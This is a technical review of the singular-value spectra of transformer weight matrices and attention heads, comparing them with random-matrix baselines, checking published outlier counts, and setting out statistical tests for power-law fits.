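Equal spectra are weak evidence that query matrices in different blocks do the same thing, because every query matrix in a model has nearly the same Marchenko–Pastur spectrum before training. The similar way training moves their spectra away from that baseline is more interesting. But a spectrum contains no information about directions, so two matrices with identical singular values can read from and write to entirely different directions.

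Blocks are also only approximately similar. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, compared eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and kinds of text. Across the models, effective rank fell in the last few layers, most clearly in the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection. The overall size of these two matrices, which write to the residual stream, grew almost linearly with depth.

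Garbers and Oh then initialized a new model with weights whose sizes and spectral concentration were typical of trained ones. After 90,000 training steps, its validation perplexity (lower is better) was 22.24, against 21.68 with standard initialization. A model initialized with another trained model's weights, except for the token embeddings, matched the standard result. This suggests that weight sizes and spectral concentration alone capture little of what a trained model has learned. However, the experiment used one main random seed and imposed an exponential decay rather than a power law.

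### No cut-off between signal and noise

Under a power law, going from rank k to rank 2k multiplies the singular value by 2^(−s) at every k, so the spectrum has no natural cutoff, and the choice of rank depends on how much accuracy one will give up to keep fewer directions. At s = 1/2, keeping 80% of the energy of 1,024 directions takes about 228 of them, 90% takes 483 and 95% takes 703.

The lack of a clear boundary between signal and noise is central to Martin and Mahoney's HTSR. In the older and smaller networks they studied, a few outliers stood clear of a random bulk, and a "size scale" separated signal from noise. In larger networks, they argued, training creates correlations at every scale, so the two can't be separated even in theory. Martin and Hinrichs later reintroduced a boundary, proposing that the start of the fitted tail marks off the subspace of the components that generalize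 best. A smooth spectrum does little to constrain that boundary, because starting points far apart can fit almost equally well.

A power-law spectrum has no cut-off, whether its energy is spread across many directions or concentrated in a few. At s = 1, for example, the top ten directions hold 94% of the energy, but the spectrum still has no break. The lack of a cut-off also describes only the singular values, and a model could still depend on some ranks far more than on others.

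### What energy leaves out

Energy counts all input directions equally, but real inputs have larger components along some directions than others. The average contribution of channel k is σ_k² multiplied by the mean square of the input's component along v_k, so a strong channel contributes nothing if no input has a component along v_k. Lee tested how much this matters by running five texts, from Shakespeare to Darwin, through the same models and decomposing the attention scores before the softmax, the step that turns them into probabilities. In a median GPT-2 head, it took 49 of the 64 directions to hold 90% of the energy of the QK matrix, but only 2 components to hold 90% of the energy of the scores on a 256-token passage. Across the five models, these counts ranged from 38 to 75 for the weights and from 2 to 11 for the scores.

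Lee suggests that the idle directions let one head serve many contexts, which would make the spread in the weights meaningful. The experiment counts how many directions each passage uses but doesn't compare which ones, so it doesn't test this. If every passage used the same few, most of the spread would be unused capacity. Staats and colleagues found that singular vectors overlap with the directions of real activations where the spectrum departs from the random baseline.

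Rotating the output of an up-projection matrix leaves its spectrum unchanged but changes what the layer computes, because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Gated MLPs multiply two projections, and Xu points out that an error in one matters only where the other is large, which depends on the data. Shihab and colleagues' theorem linking participation ratios to attention scores covers only the QK matrix, and they do not extend it to gated MLPs.

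The number of singular directions can also differ from the number of features, the separate properties of the text that a network represents. Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a matrix that reads each one and writes it back with gain 1. The matrix has two singular values, both 1.5, and a participation ratio of 2. Because the singular values are equal, the decomposition may return any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane, so at most one of the three features can lie along a singular direction. In a model with more features than dimensions, many matrices act on more features than they have singular directions.

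The spectrum of one matrix also cannot show whether several layers are redundant. If two layers each apply half of the same linear map to the residual stream, and the second layer's output does not depend on what the first wrote, their matrices have identical exponents and participation ratios, and together they use no more directions than one layer would. The spectrum can even change while the network's function stays the same. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) raises this objection to judging models by their weights alone.

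## Spectra of MLP and whole attention matrices in trained models

Researchers have surveyed whole matrices more than any other part of a transformer because they can decompose an open model's stored matrices without running it. In these surveys, query matrices consistently end training far from the random baseline, but results differ for output and value matrices and for how spectra change with depth. Some of these differences come from matrix shape and from the thresholds that separate outliers from the bulk.

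### The straight line in GPT-2

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (Conjecture, 2023) makes the broadest claim, that all weight parameters show the same singular value pattern. Conjecture plotted the singular values of every block of GPT-2 medium, which has a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, against rank on logarithmic axes. The curves are nearly straight until the last ranks, where they drop sharply at about the same point in every block. Most blocks have almost the same curve, though in some cases the singular values rise or fall steadily with depth. The post reports no fitted exponents or statistical tests, so "power law" here describes only how the curves look.

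Conjecture found that histograms of GPT-2's weights look Gaussian, but the spectra don't follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and concluded that the weights are less random than they appear. The drop at the end of the spectra suggested to the team that the matrices are slightly below full rank, and perhaps that the model has more parameters than it needs. The team also thought it likely that the weights mimic the spectrum of the training text. They took 100,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and computed how the tokens vary together. The resulting matrix, about 50,000 by 50,000, had a very clear power-law spectrum, but they noted that the data and the weights follow different power laws.

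The drop is weaker evidence than the straight stretch, because the curve of an untrained square matrix also drops sharply at the last ranks. A drop would be stronger evidence in an MLP matrix or in GPT-2's joined query-key-value array, whose random baseline falls only to 27% of its maximum.

One explanation Conjecture offered for the Gaussian histograms was that training had barely moved the weights from their Gaussian starting values. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, tested this on five Pythia models, which are open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The MLP and attention-output matrices kept a nearly Gaussian distribution of weight sizes even though they had moved far from their starting points and changed direction. Gaussian-looking weights are therefore poor evidence that a matrix is still close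 to its random start.

### Query matrices and output matrices

Staats and colleagues compared BERT (Google's 2018 text encoder), Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the random baseline. They averaged the query and output spectra over all blocks of each model. In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers and departed further from the Marchenko–Pastur curve than the output matrices did. They then looked at every type of matrix in block 10 of two of the models:

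| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Outliers at the top | Outliers at the top |
| Key, value | Outliers at the top | Outliers at both ends |
| Output | No significant outliers | No significant outliers |
| MLP up-projection | Outliers at both ends | Outliers at both ends |
| MLP gate | None in this model | Outliers at both ends |
| MLP down-projection | Outliers at both ends | No outliers at the bottom |

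The key and value row differs partly because Pythia's matrices are square and so can't have outliers at the bottom of the spectrum.

To check whether outliers reflect learning, Staats and colleagues compared each input singular vector with the principal components of the layer's real inputs. In BERT's block 10 up-projection, the largest overlap exceeded 0.5 for vectors at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the bulk. Unrelated sets of directions in 768 dimensions would give a largest overlap of about 0.12. The output matrix in block 10 of Pythia had no significant overlaps, which fits its random-looking spectrum.

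They concluded that output matrices stay close to their random initialization. Ding's Pythia result complicates this, since the output matrices there had moved far from initialization. Training can move a matrix far without giving it a few strong directions, and its spectrum would then still look random. We can therefore tell from an output matrix's spectrum that training concentrated little of its energy, but not how far the weights moved.

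The block 10 results also don't hold in every block. In block 15 of Pythia, the output matrix's top directions do match the input data, while the down-projection's smallest ones don't. Both patterns resemble block 10 at an earlier stage of training. In block 15 of Llama, the value matrix matches the data less well than in block 10. Staats and colleagues suspect that some of the weights in Llama's down-projection are redundant because it sits at the end of a gated MLP, but they did not test this.

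### Counting outliers in eleven models

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, by Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, is the largest survey of whole attention matrices and counts the outliers in eleven models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had about 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, and these held 88% of the energy. Value matrices had about 1,392 outliers, which held 79% of the energy. In LLaMA-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, value matrices had only 219 outliers, which held 43%. The team concluded that grouped-query attention leaves value matrices without a clean separation between signal and noise.

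More than a third of the spectrum is a large share to count as outliers, and much of that count results from the choice of threshold. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. The standard Marchenko–Pastur edge is the variance multiplied by (1 + √γ)². For a square matrix, γ is 1, so the estimated variance is half the median and the edge is four times the variance, or twice the median.

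In a square random matrix, however, the largest squared singular value is about six times the median. The threshold is too low for two reasons. The variance formula should divide by γ, and dividing by 1 + γ halves the variance for a square matrix. Using the median instead of the mean removes another third. The threshold therefore falls at about 57% of the true upper edge for σ. A purely random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have about 31% of its singular values above it, holding about 72% of the matrix's energy. The authors warn that their variance formula is approximate and could misplace the threshold for matrices with unusual proportions, but the error is largest for square ones.

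The table compares their averages with what the same threshold would give for a random matrix of the same shape.

| Matrix | Shape | Outliers, trained | Outliers, random | Energy, trained | Energy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | about 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,393 | about 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | about 138 | 75% | 25% |
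| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | about 138 | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 256 × 1,536 | 27 | about 26 | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 13 | about 11 | 16% | 15% |

The values in the random columns are based on the assumption that the standard formula for the edge applies. The two Qwen rows support this assumption, because their reported figures are so close to the random ones that it would be a strange coincidence if a different formula had been used.

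Relative to random matrices of the same shape, LLaMA-3's value matrices have more structure than LLaMA-2's, which changes the conclusion about grouped-query attention. Going from a square value matrix to one with a quarter as many rows cuts the random count from about 1,290 to 138, a ninefold drop, but the observed count fell only about sixfold from LLaMA-2 to LLaMA-3. The team found further evidence by looking for residual-stream dimensions that a type of matrix reads or writes with unusually large weights in at least three layers. LLaMA-2's value matrices had one such dimension and LLaMA-3's had 44. The value matrices look random by this count only in the two small Qwen models.

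The threshold also affects any experiment that uses it. Dewage and colleagues zeroed every outlier in Mistral-7B, which removed about a third of the singular values in its attention matrices, and the model's scores fell close to chance.

The same paper's table of individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero appears to repeat the singular value counts rather than provide independent evidence. Its totals match the outlier counts summed over layers (1,518.7 × 32 is 48,598 for LLaMA-2's query matrices, against 48,599 in the table). The paper's removal experiments give a separate figure of 883,337 extreme weights in LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices, or about 27,600 per matrix, compared with roughly 1,060 for Gaussian weights. Shuffling the entries would show whether extreme weights alone account for the large singular values, but the authors leave that control to future work.

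### What the counts imply about the shape of the curve

For a square matrix, the outlier count is the number of squared singular values more than twice the median. This count measures structure poorly. A matrix with a power-law spectrum of s = 0.5 over 4,096 ranks would have 1,024 such values, fewer than random noise would, even though those values would hold 84% of the matrix's energy.

In LLaMA-2's query matrices, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values are above the threshold, and they hold 88% of the energy. A power law with that many values above the threshold would need s to be about 1.16, and those values would then hold more than 99.9% of the energy. Unless the 32 layers differ widely, a single power law over all ranks therefore can't describe these matrices. An exponential decay in rank fits much better, giving an energy share of 87% for the same count. For the output matrices,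 the exponential gives 78%, compared with the reported 79%. Two averages aren't enough to identify a curve, but they suggest that most of the spectrum bends on logarithmic axes as an exponential does.

The top of the spectrum is steeper than that. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots the spectra of all 32 blocks of LLaMA-2-7B, each divided by its largest singular value. In most blocks, fewer than 400 of the query matrix's 4,096 singular values were above 17.5% of the largest. The exponential would have about 2,650 above that level, and a random square matrix about 3,200. A power law would need s of at least 0.29 to fall to 17.5% by rank 400. The query matrices therefore seem to fall steeply at first and then more gently over a long range, which is hard to capture with one exponent.

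### Flat spectra in MLP matrices

Jaiswal and colleagues found that query and key spectra fall steeply while those of the MLP up- and down-projections stay flat. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports the same contrast in LLaMA-2-13B, where the query and key matrices have heavier tails than the three MLP matrices, with more of their energy in a few leading directions.

Shape explains part of this too. The MLPs of LLaMA-2-7B are about 2.7 times as wide as its residual stream, and the smallest singular value of a random matrix with those proportions is 24% of the largest. No singular value of an untrained MLP matrix would fall below the 17.5% level, whereas 22% of an untrained query matrix's would. An MLP matrix therefore starts out with a flat spectrum, which can still look flat on a normalized rank plot after training has changed it a good deal. The outliers that Staats and colleagues found at both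 ends of the spectrum are better evidence of the effect of training, because they compared each matrix with a baseline of the same shape.

Matrix shape can't explain the difference between the query and value matrices in LLaMA-2, because both are square. Jaiswal and colleagues group the value matrices with the MLP projections, which have flat spectra, and the value matrices are also closer to random than the query matrices by outlier count. They suggest that the softmax concentrates attention on a few tokens, which pushes learning in the query and key matrices into fewer directions.

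### Similarities between models

Models with the same architecture have very similar spectra. LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B were trained separately, but for each type of matrix, their average outlier counts differ by at most ten out of 4,096 singular values, and their energy shares differ by about one percentage point. Query matrices average 275 outliers in BERT and 282 in RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

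The query matrices also look alike across architectures. Dewage and colleagues report them separately for ten models, with widths from 768 to 4,096. In these models, 36–39% of the singular values exceed the threshold, compared with 31% for random matrices, and the values above it hold 87–94% of the matrices' energy. The agreement across models is close, but the measure is coarse.

Output matrices vary more. In the six models with standard multi-head attention, 33–35% of their singular values exceed the threshold and hold 79–83% of the energy, not far above the random figures. In the five with grouped-query attention, the shares are 35–39% and 85–92%, and the output matrices are nearly as concentrated as the query matrices. Four of those five models come from developers with no model in the other group, so the attention method may not be the cause of the difference.

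This seems to conflict with the random-looking output matrices that Staats and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, but the two groups measured different versions of the model and used thresholds with opposite biases. Staats and colleagues' edge tends to be too high, so they find too few outliers. A spectrum can also stay within the edges expected for a random matrix and still be steeper than the Marchenko–Pastur curve. The output matrices of Llama 3 models probably have few very large singular values but are not random.

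Garbers and Oh compared eleven GPT-2-style models, which give the best evidence on language and training data because they share an architecture and include Russian, Vietnamese, Turkish, Japanese and Chinese models and a poem generator. The models' shared trends with depth are clearer when each model's values are rescaled to a common mean and spread, so they share the shape of a trend more than its level. Trends were weaker in the up-projection matrices and in the query, key and value matrices, which Garbers and Oh analyzed as one joined array, than in the output and down-projection matrices.

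Conjecture found that the matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth in GPT-2 small and medium, but much less in the two larger GPT-2 models.

Other surveys found different trends with depth:

- In the eleven models that Dewage and colleagues studied, the share of energy in outliers generally fell from early to late layers.
- In Pythia-410M, Staats and colleagues found more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2.
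- In LLaMA-2-7B, Jaiswal and colleagues found steeper spectra in the first and last blocks than in the middle ones.
- In the GPT-2-style models, effective rank fell only in the last few layers.

Some of these differences may arise because the studies used different measures. Dividing by the largest singular value, as Jaiswal and colleagues did, makes the result depend heavily on one direction, while the outlier count depends on the median. No survey has applied all the measures to the same models.

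Layers can also share directions, which their spectra alone don't show. In LLaMA-1-7B, the output matrices of all 32 layers write unusually strongly to residual-stream dimension 3,840, and in LLaMA-2-7B to dimension 1,512. Dewage and colleagues suggest that such dimensions serve as communication channels between layers. These shared dimensions are stronger evidence of common structure than the similar spectra are, because two random matrices have similar spectra but don't write unusually strongly to the same dimension.

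MLP matrices have the most consistent distributions of individual weights across model families. Ding fitted a two-parameter curve to the middle 80% of weight sizes in 12 models from seven families. A Gaussian matrix gives a shape parameter of about 1.20, and the median values for MLP matrices all fell between 1.186 and 1.204. Query and key matrices departed further from the Gaussian value, by amounts that depended on the architecture. Some early MLP layers in a Qwen model were an exception, with a second group of very small weights. In one block, these came largely from whole channels that training had suppressed. All of these results concern individual weights and are only weak evidence about the spectra.

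*Diffract* (2026) gives more direct evidence from models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. As training went on, the MLP spectra stayed close to the bulk with a power-law tail that HTSR describes, while the spectra of attention heads developed outliers and several narrow peaks.

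## Spectra of individual attention heads

A stored query or output matrix contains the weights of all the heads in a layer, but each head acts separately, through its own QK and OV matrices. A head's spectrum can therefore differ in shape from that of an MLP matrix or a whole attention matrix, and published measurements suggest that it usually does.

### An OV matrix beyond rank 64

Conjecture's 2023 post claimed one singular value pattern for all weight parameters, but a late 2022 post by its researchers had described heads and MLPs differently. The earlier post decomposed the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 medium to see whether singular directions correspond to recognizable groups of words, and it included a plot of one head's singular values. The plot extended past rank 64, where the OV matrix's remaining singular values are only rounding error, and this misled readers. One thought nearly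 all the values were either about 10 or about 0, which would make the matrix roughly a projection onto a 64-dimensional subspace with no preferred directions inside it. Another suspected that the values dropped steeply at first and that the scale of the vertical axis hid the drop.

A logarithmic plot of a head's singular values can include rounding errors a million times smaller than the largest value. A fivefold decline over the 64 genuine singular values then takes up only about an eighth of the axis and looks flat.

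The researchers replotted the spectrum up to rank 64. The values fell roughly exponentially, to about 0.6 by the end, with a somewhat faster fall over the first few ranks. The researchers also reported that these spectra were very consistent from head to head, and that the MLP matrices, which have no such cutoff, showed a consistent power law. So the company behind the general claim had itself described heads and MLPs differently, judging both from plots without fitting a curve.

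*Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025) uses a calculation that never produces the spurious values. Write the SVD of each slice as W_Q = A_Q Σ_Q B_Qᵀ and W_K = A_K Σ_K B_Kᵀ. Then

W_Qᵀ W_K = B_Q (Σ_Q A_Qᵀ A_K Σ_K) B_Kᵀ.

The columns of B_Q are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of B_K, so the small matrix in the middle has the same nonzero singular values as the full product. For a GPT-2 head, the small matrix is 64 × 64, while the full product is 768 × 768. The product's spectrum depends on the spectra of its two factors and on A_Qᵀ A_K, which measures how well the strong directions of the query slice line up with those of the key slice.

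### The random baseline for a product

Conjecture's researchers took the slow decline as some evidence that the head uses most of the space available to it. An untrained head also declines slowly, so the decline means little without a baseline, and for a QK or OV matrix the baseline is not the Marchenko–Pastur law. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived the limiting spectrum for a product of any number of random matrices. For a head, let c be the head dimension divided by the width of the residual stream, and scale the nonzero squared singular values so that their average is 1. Let m(z) be their moment generating function, μ₁/z + μ₂/z² + …, where μₙ is the average of their nth powers. Burda and colleagues' equation then becomes

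z = (1 + m)(1 + cm)² / m.

For a single slice, the factor (1 + cm) appears only once, giving the Marchenko–Pastur law. For the product of two slices, the edges of the spectrum are the values of z where the right-hand side, as a function of m, has a turning point. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2cm² + cm − 1 = 0. In GPT-2 small, c = 1/12, so the solutions are m = 2.21 and m = −2.71, which give edges at 2.04 and 0.38 respectively.

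| Model | c | Squared singular values, one slice | Squared singular values, product | Participation ratio of product ÷ head dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1/8 | 0.42–1.83 | 0.29–2.33 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | 1/12 | 0.51–1.66 | 0.38–2.04 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1/32 | 0.68–1.38 | 0.58–1.58 | 0.94 |

The last column is 1/(1 + 2c) because the squared singular values of the product have a mean square of 1 + 2c, compared with 1 + c for a single slice. The widening is greatest for square matrices. According to *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values of products of Ginibre random matrices* (2014), the upper edge of the squared singular values is 4 for one square Gaussian matrix and 6.75 for a product of two.

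Comparing a head with the single-matrix law will therefore make random weights appear structured. In an untrained GPT-2 head, about five of the 64 squared singular values of the QK matrix should lie above 1.66, the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge for a single matrix with the same shape and average squared singular value. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics of Multi-head Latent Attention* (2025) applies Marchenko–Pastur measures, including an outlier count, to a product of query and key matrices, so some of its outliers may not reflect learned structure.

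Random OV matrices would also show much of the shape that Conjecture's researchers saw, a roughly exponential decline with a slightly steeper start. Between ranks 16 and 48, the singular values of an untrained GPT-2 head fall by about 1% per rank, which is close to a straight line on a plot with one logarithmic axis, and they fall faster at both ends. A trained head could still differ in steepness, since the untrained spectrum falls only about 2.2-fold from the first value to the last.

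### QK matrices in GPT-2 and larger models

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* (Angerami, 2026) measured the QK spectrum of every head in GPT-2, the Pythia models, LLaMA and Mistral. The baseline, simulated from products of random Gaussian matrices with GPT-2's dimensions, was wider than the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, as the formula above predicts.

The post is marked as a work in progress, and its broad patterns are more trustworthy than any single number. Its text contradicts a figure caption about which of two example heads has the outliers, and one passage places the midpoint of the network near layer 18, though the GPT-2 it uses as its main example has only 12 blocks. In a later post, *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), Angerami leaves a rigorous random baseline for trained heads to future work.

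Most GPT-2 heads stay close to the random baseline. Their participation ratios are near the random prediction, and a clear gap separates their 64 nonzero eigenvalues from zero. The largest squared singular value is typically around 4 times the smallest, compared with about 5 times for a random head of the same shape.

Early layers depart the most from the baseline, with the largest leading singular values and the steepest spectra. In a minority of heads, mostly in the first few layers, the gap between the bulk and the outliers closes, and the distribution has a tail that Angerami calls power-law-like. This description is also based on plots, without a fitted exponent. Heads in the same layer can also differ greatly. In the first layer, some have a compact bulk close to the baseline, others have one or two dominant values, and a few have a bulk so spread out that it merges with the outliers.

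Lee's survey independently supports the comparison with noise, although it decomposed QK matrices without a random baseline. The median GPT-2 head needed 49 directions to capture 90% of its energy, while the formula above gives about 52 for a random head. In Mistral-7B, the median head needed 66, compared with about 109 for a random head. The GPT-2 heads are slightly more concentrated than noise, and the Mistral heads are much more so.

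This fits another of Angerami's findings, that larger models have systematically lower participation ratios relative to head dimension. Matrix shape alone would produce the opposite trend. In the Pythia series, the ratio for random matrices rises from 0.80 in the smallest model, with 8 heads per layer, to 0.95 in the largest, with 40, so the decline in trained models comes from training. Angerami interprets the decline as a sign that heads in larger models specialize in fewer directions. That is plausible, but a head may also rely on directions that hold little of its energy.

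Some differences between models are only in the scale of the weights. In *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), the first post of the series, Angerami found that the query and key weights of Mistral 7B have standard deviations 5 to 10 times smaller than those of LLaMA 3.1 8B, although the models have the same width and head count. The QK matrix multiplies the query and key weights, so both reductions apply to it, scaling down the whole spectrum without changing its shape. Leading singular values are therefore a poor way to compare the two models, but participation ratios are unaffected.

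In GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models, the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared singular value is orders of magnitude higher than in GPT-2 small, and the highest ratios reach the millions. Angerami does not know whether the tiny singular values are numerical artifacts or directions the heads don't use. They could strongly affect a line fitted to the whole spectrum. For models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia, LLaMA and Mistral, the measurements cover only the QK matrix at distance zero, before any rotation.

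The first post also found that the entries of single query and key slices stay close to Gaussian, while those of the QK matrix develop heavy, lopsided tails. The entries of a product of random matrices of the same sizes as GPT-2's slices are almost exactly Gaussian, so training has coordinated the two slices in a way that their separate histograms don't show. A QK matrix can therefore contain learned structure even if its singular values look random.

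### Exponential tails in other models

*Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* covers the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, up to Llama 3.1 405B. It divides each head's squared singular values by their average, makes a histogram with 24 bins, and sorts the heads of a model into six groups with similar histograms. In every model, the average histogram of each group lies close to a gamma distribution, with density

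ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(a−1) e^(−λ/θ),

where a sets the shape and θ the scale. Large values become exponentially rare under this density, so it has no power-law tail. The post sometimes calls a shape "power-law like", but the formula it gives for that shape is e^(−t), which is an exponential.

The gamma fit allows a comparison with Angerami's measure. A gamma distribution with shape a has a participation ratio of a/(a + 1) times the head dimension, so a shape of 1 means about half the directions share the energy. A random head has the same participation ratio as a gamma distribution with shape 1/(2c). This shape is 6 for GPT-2 small and 16 for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

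Fitting group averages favors smooth curves, because averaging many heads blurs outliers that appear at different places, and the heads in a group are similar by construction. With 24 bins, the far tail also contributes little to the fit measure. The result is therefore good evidence against a heavy tail in the typical head, but weaker evidence about unusual heads. The groups still differ in shape, which agrees with Angerami that heads do not all have the same spectrum.

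### Consistent to the eye, different in the statistics

Conjecture's researchers found the heads' OV matrices very consistent, while Angerami found that QK matrices varied widely between heads in a single layer. Training need not shape the two kinds of matrix in the same way. Angerami did not measure OV matrices, and Conjecture's researchers tried without success to interpret QK directions as groups of words.

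Even for the same matrix, two heads can have spectra that look alike on a plot but have very different statistics. For example, an untrained GPT-2 head has a participation ratio of about 55 out of 64. If its squared singular values are scaled to average 1 and the largest is then raised to 10, with the other 63 unchanged, the participation ratio falls to about 31. On a rank plot, the only change is that one point moves up, from about 1.4 to about 3.2 times the typical singular value. Someone comparing many curves would see the same gentle decline in the other 63 points and could reasonably call the curves consistent.

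An attention head in GPT-2 medium has only 64 singular values, compared with 1,024 for an MLP matrix, so a power law fitted to the tail of one head's spectrum may be based on only a few points. The largest few values also vary the most between heads.

A layer's whole query matrix, which stacks the query matrices of its heads, can have a spectrum that no single head has. The squared length of the whole matrix's output is the sum of the squared lengths of the heads' outputs. If all 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer scale the same input direction by a factor g, the whole matrix scales it by √12·g, or about 3.5g, so a direction that looks ordinary in each head can be a large outlier in the whole matrix. This may help explain why query matrices depart so clearly from the random baseline in surveys of whole matrices while most GPT-2 heads stay near it, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

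### Reading a head direction by direction

Researchers often study a head's singular directions as well as its spectrum. *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025) splits heads and MLPs into orthogonal singular directions and treats each as a possible separate computation. Such analyses require well-defined singular directions, but many directions are not well defined when the spectrum is flat.

When two channels have exactly the same gain, the matrix fixes the planes that their input and output directions span, but not the directions inside them. When the gains are only close, the decomposition is unique but fragile. Take two channels with gains of 1.01 and 0.99, and add a disturbance of 0.01 that links each channel's input to the other's output. The new directions lie at an angle θ to the old ones, where

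tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.01 − 0.99) = 1.

The disturbance turns the directions by 22.5 degrees but changes the gains by only about 0.4%. If the gains had been 1.5 and 0.5, it would have turned the directions by about half a degree, because the rotation depends on the size of the disturbance compared with the gap between the gains.

In the middle of an untrained GPT-2 head's spectrum, neighboring gains differ by about 1%, and many trained heads are close to this baseline. The Conjecture researchers replied to the objection that the values are too close together by saying that those in their corrected plot were reasonably spaced on a logarithmic axis. But even a tenfold decline spread evenly on that axis over 64 ranks leaves neighbors less than 4% apart. Outliers are safer to interpret individually because they are well separated from the other values, and the last few directions are also somewhat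 better separated than those in the middle. For the rest, the subspace spanned by a band of neighboring directions is more reliable than any one of them.

The directions can still be interpretable. The Conjecture researchers projected the OV directions of GPT-2 medium onto the model's vocabulary and found many clear groups of words, which random Gaussian matrices did not produce. In one late head, different directions favored words for writing, recordings and newspapers. But the strongest direction usually picked out only very common words. Brown reported something similar in a convolutional image classifier, whose top direction tended to respond to a fur or hair texture that many classes share. We would also expect related groups within one head if the decomposition had partly mixed neighboring directions, so these groups don't show that each direction is a separate unit.

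Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when such directions should match the features a model uses. They trained a small model with known features, in which a single attention head has to respond to particular pairs of them. The singular vectors of the head's QK matrix aligned almost exactly with those features, with the most important pair on the strongest direction. With four pairs, the average cosine similarity over five random starts was at least 0.997. However, the pairs had clearly different importance, even in a larger run with 20 pairs, where the target strengths fell in equal steps from 26 to 7 and neighbors differed by at least 4%. These runs don't test pairs of nearly equal importance, for which the directions would be unstable.

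In real models the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The score that a head gives to a pair of tokens is a sum over singular directions,

Σ (xᵢ·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·xⱼ),

and if features align with directions, a few terms should account for most of it. They used sentences in which the model has to work out who received something, and looked at the heads that earlier work had found to be involved. To isolate what made a head choose one token, they subtracted its average score for the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the resulting score, and the counts were mostly small in GPT-2 as well. This count can understate how many directions take part, because it stops as soon as the positive terms reach the total, even if many negative terms cancel part of them.

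To test whether the spectrum alone explained the concentration in a few terms, they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The concentration disappeared, so the particular directions matter. But the control replaced the whole basis, a much larger change than mixing vectors with neighboring singular values, so it doesn't show how finely the directions are fixed. Rotating only within bands of nearly equal singular values would show that.

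The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. A small σₖ can still yield a large term if the tokens have large components along uₖ and vₖ. A head can therefore rely on directions that hold almost none of its energy, and ranking directions by singular value can put the ones it uses for a given task near the bottom.

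## Do the spectra pass statistical tests for a power law?

Most published descriptions of these spectra as power laws rely on the appearance of a plot or on a fitted exponent, but neither is enough to show that a spectrum follows a power law. Statisticians use two further tests. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data from a true power law would plausibly deviate as much from the fitted curve as the real data do. A likelihood-ratio test compares the power law's fit with that of other distributions.

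### Goodness of fit

Clauset and colleagues built the goodness-of-fit test on simulation:

1. Fit a power law to the eigenvalues with the CSN method and record the KS distance.
2. Generate a synthetic data set of the same size. Draw values above the threshold from the fitted power law, and pick values below it at random from the real ones.
3. Fit the synthetic data from scratch and record their KS distance from their own best fit.
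4. Repeat about 2,500 times. The p-value is the fraction of synthetic sets that lie further from their fits than the real data do.

Unlike in most tests, a high p-value here favors the hypothesis being tested, the power law. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less. With little data, a high p-value gives almost no evidence for a power law. In their simulations with 100 values or fewer, the test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a log-normal or exponential distribution.

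### Likelihood ratios and the rival curves

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the observed tail is under one fitted curve than under another. Dividing its logarithm by the expected scatter gives a normalized ratio. In what follows, a positive ratio favors the power law, and a ratio beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The usual candidates are:

| Curve | Density of λ above the threshold, up to a constant | Fitted parameters |
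|---|---|---|
| Power law | λ^(−α) | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−λ/θ) | 1 |
| Truncated power law | λ^(−α) · e^(−λ/θ) | 2 |
| Stretched exponential | λ^(β−1) · e^(−(λ/θ)^β) | 2 |
| Log-normal | λ^(−1) · e^(−(ln λ − m)²/(2v²)) | 2 |

The exponential in this table is a density over eigenvalues. It is a different curve from a spectrum that decays exponentially with rank.

Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz (2013), in their paper on the Python package *powerlaw*, call the exponential the "absolute minimum" alternative to compare with a power law. A heavy tail is usually defined as one that falls more slowly than any exponential, so if a power law fits no better than an exponential, there is little reason to call the tail heavy. A better fit than the exponential is weak evidence for a power law in particular, because a log-normal or a stretched exponential with β below 1 can also fit better. The word frequencies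 in *Moby-Dick* are a textbook example of a power law, yet Alstott and colleagues found that a log-normal fits them equally well (p = 0.43).

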